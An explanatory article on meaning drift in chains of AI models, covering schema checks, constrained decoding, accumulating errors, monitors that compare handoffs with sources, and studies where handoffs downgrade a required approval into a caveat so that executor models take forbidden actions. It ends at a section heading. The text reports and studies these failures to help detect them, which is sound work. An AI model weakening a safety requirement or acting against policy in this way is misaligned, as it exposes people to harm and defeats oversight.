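# Detecting meaning drift behind a stable format in chains of AI models

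## What it means for content to fail while the format holds

A pipeline, or chain, of AI models is a sequence of model calls in which each call's output is the next call's input. An insurer might use one model to transcribe a phone call, another to summarise the transcript and a third to turn the summary into a claims record. A handoff is the text or record that one stage passes to the next. The source is the text or record that entered the first stage, and later stages often don't receive it.

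Software can easily check that a handoff has the right form, but checking that its content still agrees with the source is much harder. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that connects applications to language models, notes that engineers have no established convention for monitoring this agreement. In one of its examples, a proxy, which relays messages between the application and the model, drops one of the user's messages. The model answers without it, the reply is well-formed data, and the web layer records a success.

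Meaning drift is a change, across one or more stages, in content that the task requires the pipeline to preserve. Drift is called silent corruption when the checks running at the time don't flag an error. Engineers have three main kinds of methods for detecting drift. Round trips transform a text, transform it back and compare the result with the original. Quality estimation predicts how good an output is without a known correct answer. Measures of semantic equivalence test whether two texts mean the same thing.

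### Schema checks and constrained decoding

Models usually pass records to other software in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. A schema describes the record the receiving program needs: which fields must be present, whether each value is a number, a string or a list, and sometimes which values a field may take. A schema check automatically tests whether an output fits this description, and it compares the output only with the schema. If the schema requires a number for pressure, a record that gives 2.4 passes even if the gauge showed a different value.

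Constrained decoding makes most failures of this test impossible. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability p for every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding acts between that computation and the choice. Software first compiles the schema into a grammar, often a finite-state machine, which is a table of positions in the document and the symbols that may follow at each. At every step it looks up the current position, sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others:

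p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), where the sum runs over the allowed tokens u.

Once the model has opened a pressure field, the mask allows only tokens that can begin a number, so the model cannot write "high" or "unknown". It can write 4 or 2, and masking does not change the ratio between their probabilities. The mask depends on the grammar and the text the model has written so far, not on the source.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell schema enforcement as a feature, according to *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting records from documents. OpenAI's guide to *Structured Outputs* promises that the model will not omit a required field or return a value outside a fixed list. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the promise does not hold if the model refuses the request or the response ends early. Each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema standard,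 and *ExtractBench* found that enforcement could even lower the share of valid outputs on large, deeply nested schemas.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) scored form and content separately for five open models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model, and constrained decoding raised this to 100% for all five. Content also improved, because some errors involved both form and content. For example, two models had written receipt prices as text where the schema required numbers, and the constraints made them produce numbers with the right values. Other content errors remained. On a task that called for a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search, with or without constraints, and the record was still valid because the schema required at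 least one call. Under one of the two decoding programs, Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls, but its email body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." and the output still received full marks.

Larger models also return valid records with wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the returned record with a checked answer. GPT-5.4 returned a valid record for 99.9% of the text items, but 82.5% of its values matched. The best score of any model was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Turning on the provider's schema enforcement for three models on the transcripts changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

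These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they were. The benchmark demands an exact match, so "United States" in place of "American" scores zero, as does a correct list in a different order. GPT-5.4 scored 88.7% on text under a softer measure that gives credit for shared words. The team also turned reasoning off where it could, newer models have since replaced those it tested, and one of the 21 models was its own. But strict marking doesn't explain some errors. In one transcript, a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35".

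Human checking avoids the problem of synonyms. For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset of records that models extracted from web pages, three of the researchers compared 100 records with the original pages. Every record fitted its schema by construction, but the researchers changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%).

A schema also tests only what its writer put into it. Li and Guo (2026), in *SilentProbe*, audited 2,501 published descriptions of web interfaces and found that 40.1% stated at least one constraint in prose that the schema left out. They then sent faulty requests to live services. Where the constraint was in machine-checkable form, the service reported the error in all 111 cases. Where it existed only in prose, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. Better schemas could therefore close part of the gap between form and content, but no schema written in advance can contain the reading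 that a gauge will show on a given day.

### A case from industrial logs

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The prototype sent the model the whole log and the schema in a single prompt and requested the whole document. Every output was well-formed JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. Some sections lacked their subfields and others held empty lists, so an incoming crew could have seen a summary with no events or pending tasks after a shift that had both.

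The same outputs passed the format check and failed the team's own validator. The format check tested only whether the text parsed, while the validator also tested whether each required section existed, whether its lists had entries and whether its values were non-null. Because a loss can be silent under one check and obvious under another, the definition of silent corruption has to mention the checks running at the time. Constrained decoding would probably have restored the missing fields, but it would not have filled the lists, since an empty list is valid unless the schema sets a minimum length. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, reports the same pattern in small models, whose outputs had the correct structure but left most fields empty.

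The team checked whether the value for each field in the schema already existed in the log. More than half did, including timestamps, entry numbers and severity levels. Ordinary code now copies those values, and the model decides only things like which section an entry belongs in. Compliance rose from 0% to 47%, and every summary that still failed came from a shift in which the operator had logged no system conditions. An empty section in those summaries could mean that nothing had happened or that the system had lost something. After the team made the pipeline record what it had looked for and not found, compliance reached 100%.

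That result is narrow because all the logs were synthetic and the validator tested for presence, which the team calls more basic than factual accuracy, so a summary that put a real fault in the wrong category would still pass.

### Drift is relative to a task

A stage that summarises is supposed to omit details, and a stage that translates changes every word, so a difference between input and output counts as drift only if it affects content the stage must preserve. The task determines which content that is and what may change. One way to specify what must be preserved is as a list of questions, such as "What was the pressure?" and "May the crew reopen the valve?" The stage has drifted if its output answers any of these questions differently from its input, leaves one unanswered that the input answered, or answers one that the input left open.

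*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for studying failures among AI agents in organisations, builds the same idea into its definition of risk. Each risk pairs an operation, such as a handoff or a summary, with a property that the operation must preserve. An evaluator inspects the record of a run together with the relevant policies and source facts, and assigns 1 if the property still holds and 0 if it does not. If the evidence is inconclusive, the case stays unassessed.

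For a whole chain the comparison runs from the last output back to the source, because a late stage can copy an early stage's mistake faithfully. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, define drift along a chain of messages m₀ → m₁ → … → m_K as

D(φ(m₀), φ̂(m_K)) > 0.

Here φ(m₀) is the meaning the task assigns to the first message, φ̂(m_K) is the meaning the last agent takes from the last message, and D is any measure of difference that suits the task. Since φ̂ may depend on what the agent has seen before, the formula covers drift in how the agent reads a message as well as in the message's wording.

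The amount of drift counted depends on what someone decides to include in the protected set. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents in a row turned product reports into advertisements. The evaluation coded 61 instances of drift: 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications. But any advertisement leaves out most of a laboratory report. The scoring guide reserved its middle grades for the loss of important constraints, as when a product that is waterproof only in a pool becomes "beach-ready", and few readers would object to counting that as drift. However, the agents had no instruction to limit drift. A pipeline's designer who wants a constraint to survive has to state it for both the models and whatever checks them.

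Drift is also different from error in general. If the person who wrote the source misread a gauge and the pipeline passes on the wrong figure unchanged, the pipeline has not drifted, and comparing its output with the source will not reveal the mistake.

### Kinds of drift

Researchers divide the ground differently, but six kinds cover most of what they report.

- Deletion: required content disappears, as in the empty sections of the Microsoft summaries.
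- Altered value: another number, date, name or option takes the place of the right one, as when "15 to 35" became "25 to 35".
- Added claim: the output asserts something that the source does not support. One model in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues listed a person as an "American country music artist" where the text supported only "country music artist".
- Changed reference: the same name comes to stand for another thing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that two organisations can share a schema and still attach different meanings to a field called "deadline" or "authorised".
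- Lost hedge: a sign of doubt, or of who made a claim, drops out. Ma and colleagues give the example of "the customer claims the integration is certified", which a later record states as "the integration is certified".
- Weakened requirement: an obligation becomes advice, or, in the terms of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a stop turns into a caveat.

How often each kind occurs depends on the work. More than half of the changes in the advertising experiment were omissions. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), who built AgentAsk, a module that asks clarifying questions at handoffs, found a more even spread when they audited 824 execution logs from multi-agent systems. Of the errors, 36.8% were distorted facts, units or structures that later agents took as true, 29.1% were missing details, and 27.3% were names or variables that had come to refer to different things. The remaining 6.8% were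 tasks given to an agent without the right skill, which is more a fault in the division of labour than in the content.

Counting characters or fields could reveal a deletion that empties a field or markedly shortens a text, or an added claim that brings a new field or a long new passage. It would rarely reveal the other four kinds. Swapped digits take up the same space, a name that changes its meaning keeps its spelling, and switching between "must" and "should" changes the length by only two characters.

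The schema itself can cause drift. Ma and colleagues simulated a workflow in which one finance manager was personally inclined to approve a discount, but the committee with the power to approve it had never received a request. The customer database allowed four values for the status of a discount, and none of them described this situation. The status of the decision first went wrong in that database entry in 41 of 150 runs, more often than in any other record in the chain. Constrained decoding does not help when every allowed value is false, because it forces the model to choose one of them. Adding four fields to the schema did not help either. The final email to the customer misstated the status of the decision in 12 of 30 runs with the extra fields and in 9 of 30 without them.

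### A worked example

The following case is constructed. A technician writes a note: "Valve B-12 must not be reopened until the pressure test passes; reading 4.2 bar, provisional." Three stages later the pipeline delivers this record:

```
{
  "valve": "B-12",
  "pressure": 2.4,
  "status": "confirmed",
  "action": "reopen; pressure test recommended"
}
```

The schema requires a string for the valve, a number in bar for the pressure, either "provisional" or "confirmed" for the status, and text for the action. The record passes, and it would also pass a validator like Microsoft's because no field is missing or empty.

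| Source | Record | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 bar | 2.4 | Altered value |
| The reading is provisional | Status "confirmed" | Lost hedge, and an added claim, since nobody confirmed the reading |
| The valve must stay closed for now | "reopen" | Deletion of the prohibition, and an added instruction in its place |
| The test must pass first | "pressure test recommended" | Weakened requirement |
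| Valve B-12 | "B-12" | None |

Some of the differences are harmless. The sentence has become a set of fields and the unit has moved into the schema, and the task allows both. The table has no example of changed reference, but the record makes one possible. In the note, "provisional" described the reading. If a maintenance program interprets "status" as describing the test, it will treat the valve as having passed, even if the record is unchanged.

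### Two neighbouring notions

Engineers also use "drift" to describe a deployed model's behaviour changing over time, because the provider has updated the model or the incoming data have changed. The same request might get one answer in March and a different one in June. Meaning drift happens within a single run, so even a pipeline whose models never change can turn 4.2 into 2.4 on its first day.

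Meaning drift differs from model collapse, which also occurs when one model's output feeds another. In model collapse, training on earlier models' output damages the new model's learned parameters, which affects everything it then writes. Meaning drift damages the text passing through the chain and leaves the models unchanged.

### What a monitor can compare, and how to score it

A monitor is any program or person that looks for drift. What it can find depends on what it can compare with the output. With the source, it can in principle find every change in the table above. With only the input to the last stage, it may find none, because if the previous handoff already contained 2.4 and "confirmed", the last stage copied both correctly. A reference, meaning a known correct output that a person has usually written, settles most questions, but references exist mainly in test sets because nobody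 has yet written the correct record for a live pipeline.

A monitor that sees only the output can judge only whether it is plausible. It might flag that an order to reopen a valve does not fit with a recommendation to test it, but it cannot determine that the gauge read 4.2. Plausible output can get past extensive testing, as *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) found in eight weeks of incident reports from one production agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% from recurring. The most effective way to detect incidents was to have a person read what the system produced.

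Translation researchers often grade content errors with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator marks the type and severity of each error in a translation and subtracts a weighted penalty for it. If the penalty is one point for a minor error and five for a major one, a translation with two minor errors and one major error loses seven points.

Recall is the share of real errors that a detector flags, the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. In another workflow that Ma and colleagues simulated, an assistant passed on answers from a specialist with access to confidential records. A language model acting as judge found restricted information in the final answers of 70 of the 90 runs. A detector that searched for a list of telltale phrases flagged 64 of the 70 and none of the other 20, so its recall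 was 91.4%, its false alarm rate was zero and its precision was 100%. A detector that searched for exact strings planted in the records flagged only 32 of the 70, a recall of 45.7%, because the models had paraphrased what they disclosed.

Both calculations assume the judge's verdicts are correct. Also, 20 sound answers are too few to show that false alarms never happen. A detector that wrongly flags 14% of sound answers would still flag none of the 20 about 5% of the time.

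## How small changes add up from one model to the next

Suppose that a source contains several separate facts and that each gets through any one stage intact with probability p. If the stages act independently and a lost fact never returns, a fact survives k stages with probability

p × p × … × p = p^k.

With p = 0.99, a fact survives 20 stages about 82% of the time and 100 stages about 37% of the time. If the n facts in a record survive independently, the chance that all of them are intact after k stages is p^(nk). A record of ten facts then has only a 13% chance of getting through 20 stages without an error, although it keeps about eight of the ten on average. A stage that makes few mistakes when tested alone may therefore be too unreliable for a long chain.

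### Where the simple model fails

One error can cause others, because a later model usually treats its input as true and fits the rest of the text around it. If a stage turns "must not be reopened" into "may be reopened", the next stage is less likely to keep the pressure test. Whether the second fact survives now depends on whether the first did, and losses can come faster than p^k predicts.

A later stage can also undo an error. Let a be the probability that a stage damages an intact fact, and b the probability that it restores a damaged one. The share of intact facts after k stages, s_k, then follows

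s_(k+1) = (1 − a) s_k + b (1 − s_k),

which settles at b / (a + b) instead of falling to zero. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, three quarters of the facts are intact even in a very long chain. With b = 0, the formula reduces to p^k, where p = 1 − a. The size of b depends largely on what the stage can see. A model that receives only the previous output might restore the year of a famous battle from general knowledge, but it has no way to restore a gauge reading.

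*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) measured this kind of recovery in agents that passed on a position for or against something, together with a written reason. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the position an agent received differed from the one it reached from the evidence alone. In those cases, the agent changed the position 42% of the time, and on average it moved 24% of the way back to its own reading. If every later stage did the same, five stages would shrink a distortion to about a quarter of its original size. Because each agent moves towards its own judgement, this helps only if that judgement is right.

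Most of the influence from one agent to the next came through the written reasons. Average drift in position was 0.097 when agents passed on both the reasons and the numbers, 0.067 when they passed on only the reasons, and 0.021 when they passed on only the numbers.

The discount workflow that Ma and colleagues simulated also stopped many errors along the way. Of 150 runs, 96 showed a sign of drift at some point, but in 60 of those the drift never reached the customer. Some kinds of content survived much better than others. At the first handoff, 137 of 146 summaries dropped the manager's expression of doubt, while errors about the scope of the decision stayed between 0% and 3.3% at every handoff.

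Losses can also come all at once. One stage might damage one fact in a hundred in every run, while another copies perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and destroys the whole record in the other. Both have p = 0.99, and 20 stages of either kind keep 82% of the facts on average, so an average survival curve cannot distinguish them. But the second kind leaves 82% of the records perfect and 18% destroyed, which is closer to what happens in long chains of document edits.

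### Repeated translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how errors accumulate by translating English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times, with each new loop starting from the English text the previous one had produced. They used 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles from 2024. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each repeated the process separately for six languages.

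The team compared each English version with the original. They measured similarity of wording or meaning with five standard scores: BLEU, ROUGE-1, chrF, METEOR and BERTScore. For factual content they used FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and calculates the share that a reference supports. The original document served as the reference and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. FActScore can miss deletions because it covers only claims that are still in the output, so a version cut to one correct sentence would get full marks.

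Facts disappeared much faster through Thai than through French. On the news articles, the average gradient of the factual score was −0.004 for Llama through French and −0.018 through Thai. For Mistral, the figures were −0.007 and −0.038. These gradients are better for ranking the chains than for predicting losses, because a score that starts at 1 cannot fall by 0.038 a hundred times. Languages in the Latin script generally did better than the others. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less of the other languages in training, but they did not test this.

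One news article reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated the article into Thai and back. After two loops, the slabs had become a single slab and the car was damaged rather than written off. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it and caused an explosion, and after 100, the compensation had gone to a small car. The number 50,000 remained throughout, but the currency changed and the amount went from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, so a check for the number alone would have passed every version.

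Mixing the two models had no consistent effect. The mixed chain lost facts at about the same rate as Mistral alone through French. Its gradient through Thai was −0.035, slightly better than Mistral's but much worse than Llama's, as one would expect if Mistral, the weaker model, caused most of the loss.

The team also ran chains that passed through several languages in each loop. With French, Thai and both models, the factual score was 0.063 after ten loops and 0.04 after 100. At the rate of loss in the first ten loops, it would have fallen to about 0.004 after 20. Adding a third model, Gemma-2-9B, raised the score at the tenth loop to 0.075, while adding Chinese and German instead lowered it to 0.054. The extra languages also increased the number of translations per loop from three to five, so the lower score could be due to the variety of languages, the longer loop, or both.

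Lowering the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, reduced the drift. In a test on 30 news articles with Llama and French, the factual score at a temperature close to zero dropped slightly over the first two loops and then barely changed. At a temperature of 1 it kept falling. One article reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined two national associations after booing during their anthems. At near-zero temperature, the text still had this right after 100 loops. At 0.75 the reason for the penalty had become offensive anthems, and at 1 it was unspecified "incidents".

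Tighter prompts helped too. The main prompt asked the model to preserve all the original meaning. The model preserved more when a stricter prompt also prohibited adding, omitting or modifying any detail, and less when it was simply asked to translate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found the same effect in a rerun of an earlier experiment, in which 15 agents passed on a message in their own words. The earlier team had told the agents to be as accurate as possible, and without that instruction the message moved away from the original significantly faster.

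### Newer models

The models in the translation experiment had seven to nine billion parameters, and much stronger ones have since appeared. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a similar test on Gemini 3.0 Flash with a different task. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 items in it, including names, sums, dates, quotations and hedges. Each call gave the model the previous message and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 calls each.

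On average, 8.8 of the 26 items survived 100 steps. The chains fell to about nine items in the first 20 steps and then levelled off. A constant p of about 0.989 would give the same result after 100 steps but would leave 21 items after 20. The chains didn't follow that pattern because some items were more fragile than others. If item i has its own survival probability p_i, the expected share left after k steps is the average of all the p_i^k. Fragile items disappear first, so the rate of loss falls. The name of the city survived in every chain, while hedges and attributed claims had a half-life of one step.

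Some of this loss was legitimate, since the instruction allowed the model to leave out whatever was unimportant, but later stages still had only what remained to work with. When the researchers asked the model to present the last message to a human reader, the average number of items went from 8.7 to 8.8. The final texts were about 50 words long and scored 0.78 for similarity to the original on a measure of overall meaning, although two thirds of the marked items were gone.

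In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had recent models paraphrase sentences repeatedly and measured whether the expressed certainty changed. How the change accumulated depended on the material. In scientific findings, most of it came with the first paraphrase. In radiology reports it kept growing, and a Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The figure after five would have been 67% if every sentence had faced the same 20% risk each time and no change had ever reversed.

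Both experiments show that newer models still lose content in chains. Neither repeats the translation test, so they do not show how much more slowly a current model would lose facts when translating through French or Thai.

### Chains in which each stage has a different job

Most real pipelines are shorter than these and do not repeat the same operation at each step. In Huang and colleagues' advertising pipeline, an agent acting as a research engineer interpreted a technical report that the other agents did not see. A second agent, acting as an advertising designer, wrote copy from that interpretation, and a third, acting as a product manager, polished the copy.

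GPT-5 then compared the final advertisement with the report and scored the drift from 1 (full agreement) to 10 (fabrication). Scores of 4 to 6 mean lost constraints, and scores of 7 to 8 mean severe inaccuracies, such as promising everyone a battery life achieved only in a laboratory. Over three runs each, five products had average scores of 6.33, 6.33, 7.33, 5.67 and 6.33.

The scores show that the advertisements were unfaithful, but not that the handoffs caused this. The judge did not score the two intermediate texts, so the drift could have come from any of the three agents. The researchers also did not compare the chain with a single agent writing an advertisement directly from the report, which might have exaggerated just as much. They suspect that the meaning drifted because the later agents could not see the report, but they did not test a version in which those agents could. They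 note that sharing all the earlier texts would use more tokens.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models answer questions on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, in 500 runs. Each model received the original prompt and all the earlier outputs. The team split each answer into claims and calculated a hallucination score by combining each claim's similarity to a list of reference facts with a language model's verdict. A higher score means the claims have less support. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

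Tracking individual claims helps explain how both could fall. Between one agent and the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected and 19.4% had an error that became milder. Errors persisted in another 21.3% and grew in 7.3%. The claim disappeared in 11.4% of cases, and in 3.8% the next agent spoiled or removed something that had been right. Deleting a doubtful claim improves the hallucination score even if the claim was true.

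The main comparison has a flaw, because the models seem to have kept fixed places in the chain. Llama-3-70B's average score over the whole benchmark matches that of the third agents to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's matches that of the first agents. The fall in score from first to last could therefore partly reflect a change of model. A separate test that varied the order suggests that both the model and its position matter. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, which is lower than its 0.42 in first place but higher than the 0.263 and 0.271 of chains that ended with Llama. Accuracy hardly fell when GPT-5.3 came last, so the loss of accuracy may have more to do with the final model than with the length of the chain.

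This study also uses reference facts about the topic, and the chain had no source document to preserve, so the score does not measure drift from a source. If an agent replaced one true statement about DNA with another, the score would not reflect the change. In a pipeline that was supposed to pass on the first statement, the same replacement would count as both a deletion and an added claim.

### Does repeated paraphrasing settle down?

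In a long chain that repeats one operation, the text may eventually stop changing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. They measured differences by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their measure of a two-step cycle was

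τ = 1 − the average distance between each version and the version two steps earlier.

Perfect alternation between two texts gives τ = 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, and Llama-3-70B scored lowest at 0.60. One sentence about the US Senate filibuster switched between calling it a "safeguard" and a "protection".

If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, which helps explain the cycle. As the chain went on, the models assigned higher probability to both the next version and the previous one. Cycles persisted when the team alternated prompts or models or raised the temperature, and they also appeared in translation and in polishing text. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each step barely weakened the cycles, but swapping words around weakened them more.

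Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found that whether a chain starts repeating itself depends on how the model chooses its tokens. When the model always took the most probable token, chains usually reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few steps. When it sampled at a temperature of 0.7, they often continued to produce new sentences. Between 66% and 76% of chains of 500 paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 steps.

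Differences in method help reconcile the two results. Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates at each step and kept the most probable, which pushes a chain towards repetition. They also counted near matches, while Geng and colleagues counted only exact ones. A chain can stay close to two phrasings for a long time without repeating either exactly.

A chain that settles down can still be wrong in either case. A fixed point is a text that the model returns unchanged, and that text can be false. Geng and colleagues give an example that starts from "We begin with a prologue." Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", which is harmless. Llama-3.1-8B wrote at the first step that "the story commences" with a prologue, and then alternated between that and "the narrative begins". The speaker, "we", does not appear in any of the six versions shown. If the speaker mattered to the task,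 the chain was wrong from its first step, even though it was stable.

### Drift from the previous stage and drift from the source

Geng and colleagues calculated their similarity scores in two ways: stepwise, between each version and the one before it, and cumulatively, between each version and the starting sentence. For a chain of messages m₀, m₁, …, m_k, stepwise drift at the last stage is D(m_(k−1), m_k) and source drift is D(m₀, m_k). If D is a true distance, such as unscaled edit distance, the two are related by

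D(m₀, m_k) ≤ D(m₀, m₁) + D(m₁, m₂) + … + D(m_(k−1), m_k).

The total change in the text can't exceed the sum of the changes at each step, but it can be much smaller because even large changes can cancel out. Small changes in the same direction add up. Suppose a check at each handoff accepts any change in a number of up to 5%. If every stage lowers the valve's pressure reading by 4.5%, the reading falls from 4.2 to 2.4 bar in 12 stages and passes every check.

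| | Output agrees with the source | Output disagrees with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Last stage changed little | The chain has preserved the content | An earlier stage made an error and later ones copied it |
| Last stage changed a lot | The last stage repaired an earlier error | The last stage made a new error, or failed to repair an old one |

A monitor that compares only the last two messages can detect whether the meaning changed between them, but not whether the latest message still matches the original. It therefore misses errors introduced earlier in the chain, and it might raise an alarm when a model corrects one.

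An accurate comparison with the source avoids both mistakes, but a comparison made only at the end of the chain does not identify the stage at fault, so the two measures are useful together. Ma and colleagues compared every record in their workflow with the facts, so they could see where the status of the discount first went wrong. Apart from the cases that began in the customer database, the error first appeared in a later summary of the deal in 15 runs and in the draft of the email in nine.

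## When the facts survive but their force does not

In the valve example, the technician's note contained the clause "must not be reopened until the pressure test passes". Three stages later, the record read "reopen; pressure test recommended". Both texts mention the valve, the reopening and the test, so a search for missing topics would find nothing wrong. But the test had changed from a requirement to a recommendation, so a crew following the record could reopen the valve before the test passed.

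The note lets the crew run the test or leave the valve closed, while the record also lets it reopen the valve. A condition has force as long as it keeps the next stage from taking some action until someone meets the condition. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) sets a stricter standard for safety rules: a rule must be available at the moment of action, attached to the authority behind the action, checkable against the action's effect, and possible to reconstruct afterwards. By that standard, a rule can lose its force even if its wording stays the same, for example if it stays in a file that the stage operating the valve never receives.

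### How a requirement turns into a caveat

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, by Sun and colleagues at Shenzhen University, tested whether a condition that one model has correctly identified is still treated as binding by the next model. Each task was an invented office request that could not go ahead until a condition was met. In one, the goal was to send a redacted vendor summary before a deadline, but sharing it outside the company required a security review, and the approval was missing.

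A reviewer model read the full file and identified the problem. A second call wrote a handoff with a text, a recommended action and some status fields. An executor model then chose an action from a list. It received the handoff, the goal and the deadline, but not the full policy or the approval records. In the vendor case, the handoff still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality that could follow later. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and chose to send the summary anyway.

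The researchers describe a blocking condition, or blocker, by four fields. For the valve, they would be:

- Stop status: whether the action has to wait. The valve must stay closed.
- Prerequisite: what would lift the stop. The pressure test has to pass.
- Owner: who can settle the matter. The technician's note doesn't name anyone.
- Fallback: what the next stage may do in the meantime. It can leave the valve closed and ask for the test.

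A blocker counted as deactivated if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, left it out or lost fields that the executor needed. An action counted as forbidden if the original policy ruled it out. The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations, and the reviewer had correctly identified the blocker in every episode. In the control episodes, the handoff carried the blocker forward unchanged. In the others, the prompt or the context pushed the writer towards a particular way of rewriting it.

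| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it forward unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for a later stage to sort out (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Repeatedly called the matter low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
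| Put an existing plan ahead of it | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Multi-hop compression damaged the most handoffs, but ownership deferral led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. There were about eight forbidden actions for every ten deactivated blockers under deferral, and about three for every ten under compression. One likely reason is that the two methods left different things in the handoff. Compression removed the stop status in 86.1% of cases but the fallback in only 54.2%, so almost half of the compressed handoffs still gave the executor a safe alternative. Deferral could instead supply a reason to go ahead, which may be more dangerous than leaving information out. In one example, the handoff presented an old memory note as apparent authorisation and did not say who had to get approval.

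A second comparison fits this explanation. Light summaries deactivated 25% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions. Longer simulated chains, whose prompts also stressed that everyone had agreed to deliver, deactivated every blocker and led to forbidden actions in up to 83.3% of episodes. However, the procedures differed in length, framing and format all at once. The scoring may also have favoured compression, because the researchers recorded the safe fallback whenever the executor had requested no action and the handoff recommended none.

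### Repairing the handoff and checking permission

Sun and colleagues tested what would restore a blocker's force in 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. They ran each version of the handoffs through two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per version. Without repair, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. When they added all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero. When they left out only the stop status, recognition was 40.6% and forbidden actions were 7.0%. When they left out any one of the other fields instead, recognition stayed above 90% and forbidden actions stayed at zero.

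In a separate test, the researchers added one field at a time to newly written handoffs. Without repair, 81.2% of the executors' choices were forbidden. Adding the prerequisite alone reduced this only to 73.4%, but the stop status alone reduced it to zero. For the valve, this suggests that "do not reopen" would be much more likely to keep the executor from reopening it than a reminder about the outstanding pressure test. However, besides adding a sentence, the researchers also updated the status fields and, when they inserted the fallback, replaced the recommended action.

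They then left the 64 handoffs as they were and changed the executor's instructions. Asking it to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a stricter instruction or a simulated permission lookup cut them to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a deactivated blocker.

A monitor that counts only forbidden actions would give the repaired and damaged handoffs almost the same score. But the damaged handoffs remain in the system, and a planner or auditor that later reads one without the permission check starts from a false account of what the policy allows. The monitor would also miss the damage in the light summaries, where a quarter of the blockers had lost their force before any executor did something wrong. Outcomes show only whether the last safeguard worked, so the monitor has to compare the handoff with the source to check whether the condition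 survived.

The percentages depend heavily on the design. The executor was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative, stop for an explicit blocker, and continue despite a caveat. Once a handoff had turned the blocker into a caveat, an executor that went ahead was following its instructions. The 85.2% therefore measures how much harm a bad handoff does when the executor follows it, and an executor with access to the policy might do better. The tasks were also synthetic, and in the multi-hop episodes a single model call simulated the whole sequence of summaries.

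The study's design partly guaranteed the preservation scores. The researchers put the blocker into the control handoffs themselves, and they scored a repaired handoff as preserved whenever all four fields had been inserted. The informative results of the repair are therefore whether the executor recognised the blocker and what it did. The scoring of other handoffs relied partly on the writing model's judgement of its own text, so five other models judged 240 handoffs as a check, without knowing which condition each came from. They found deactivation in 1.6% of the handoffs meant to keep the blocker and about 90% of the rest, so the contrast doesn't depend on the original scoring.

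The deactivation rate depends on the model. Across all conditions, Qwen3.5-397B deactivated 16.2% of blockers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning deactivated 70.4%. GPT-5.4-mini deactivated 22.7% but never chose a forbidden action. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 without reasoning deactivated 2.9%.

### Rules disappear faster than facts

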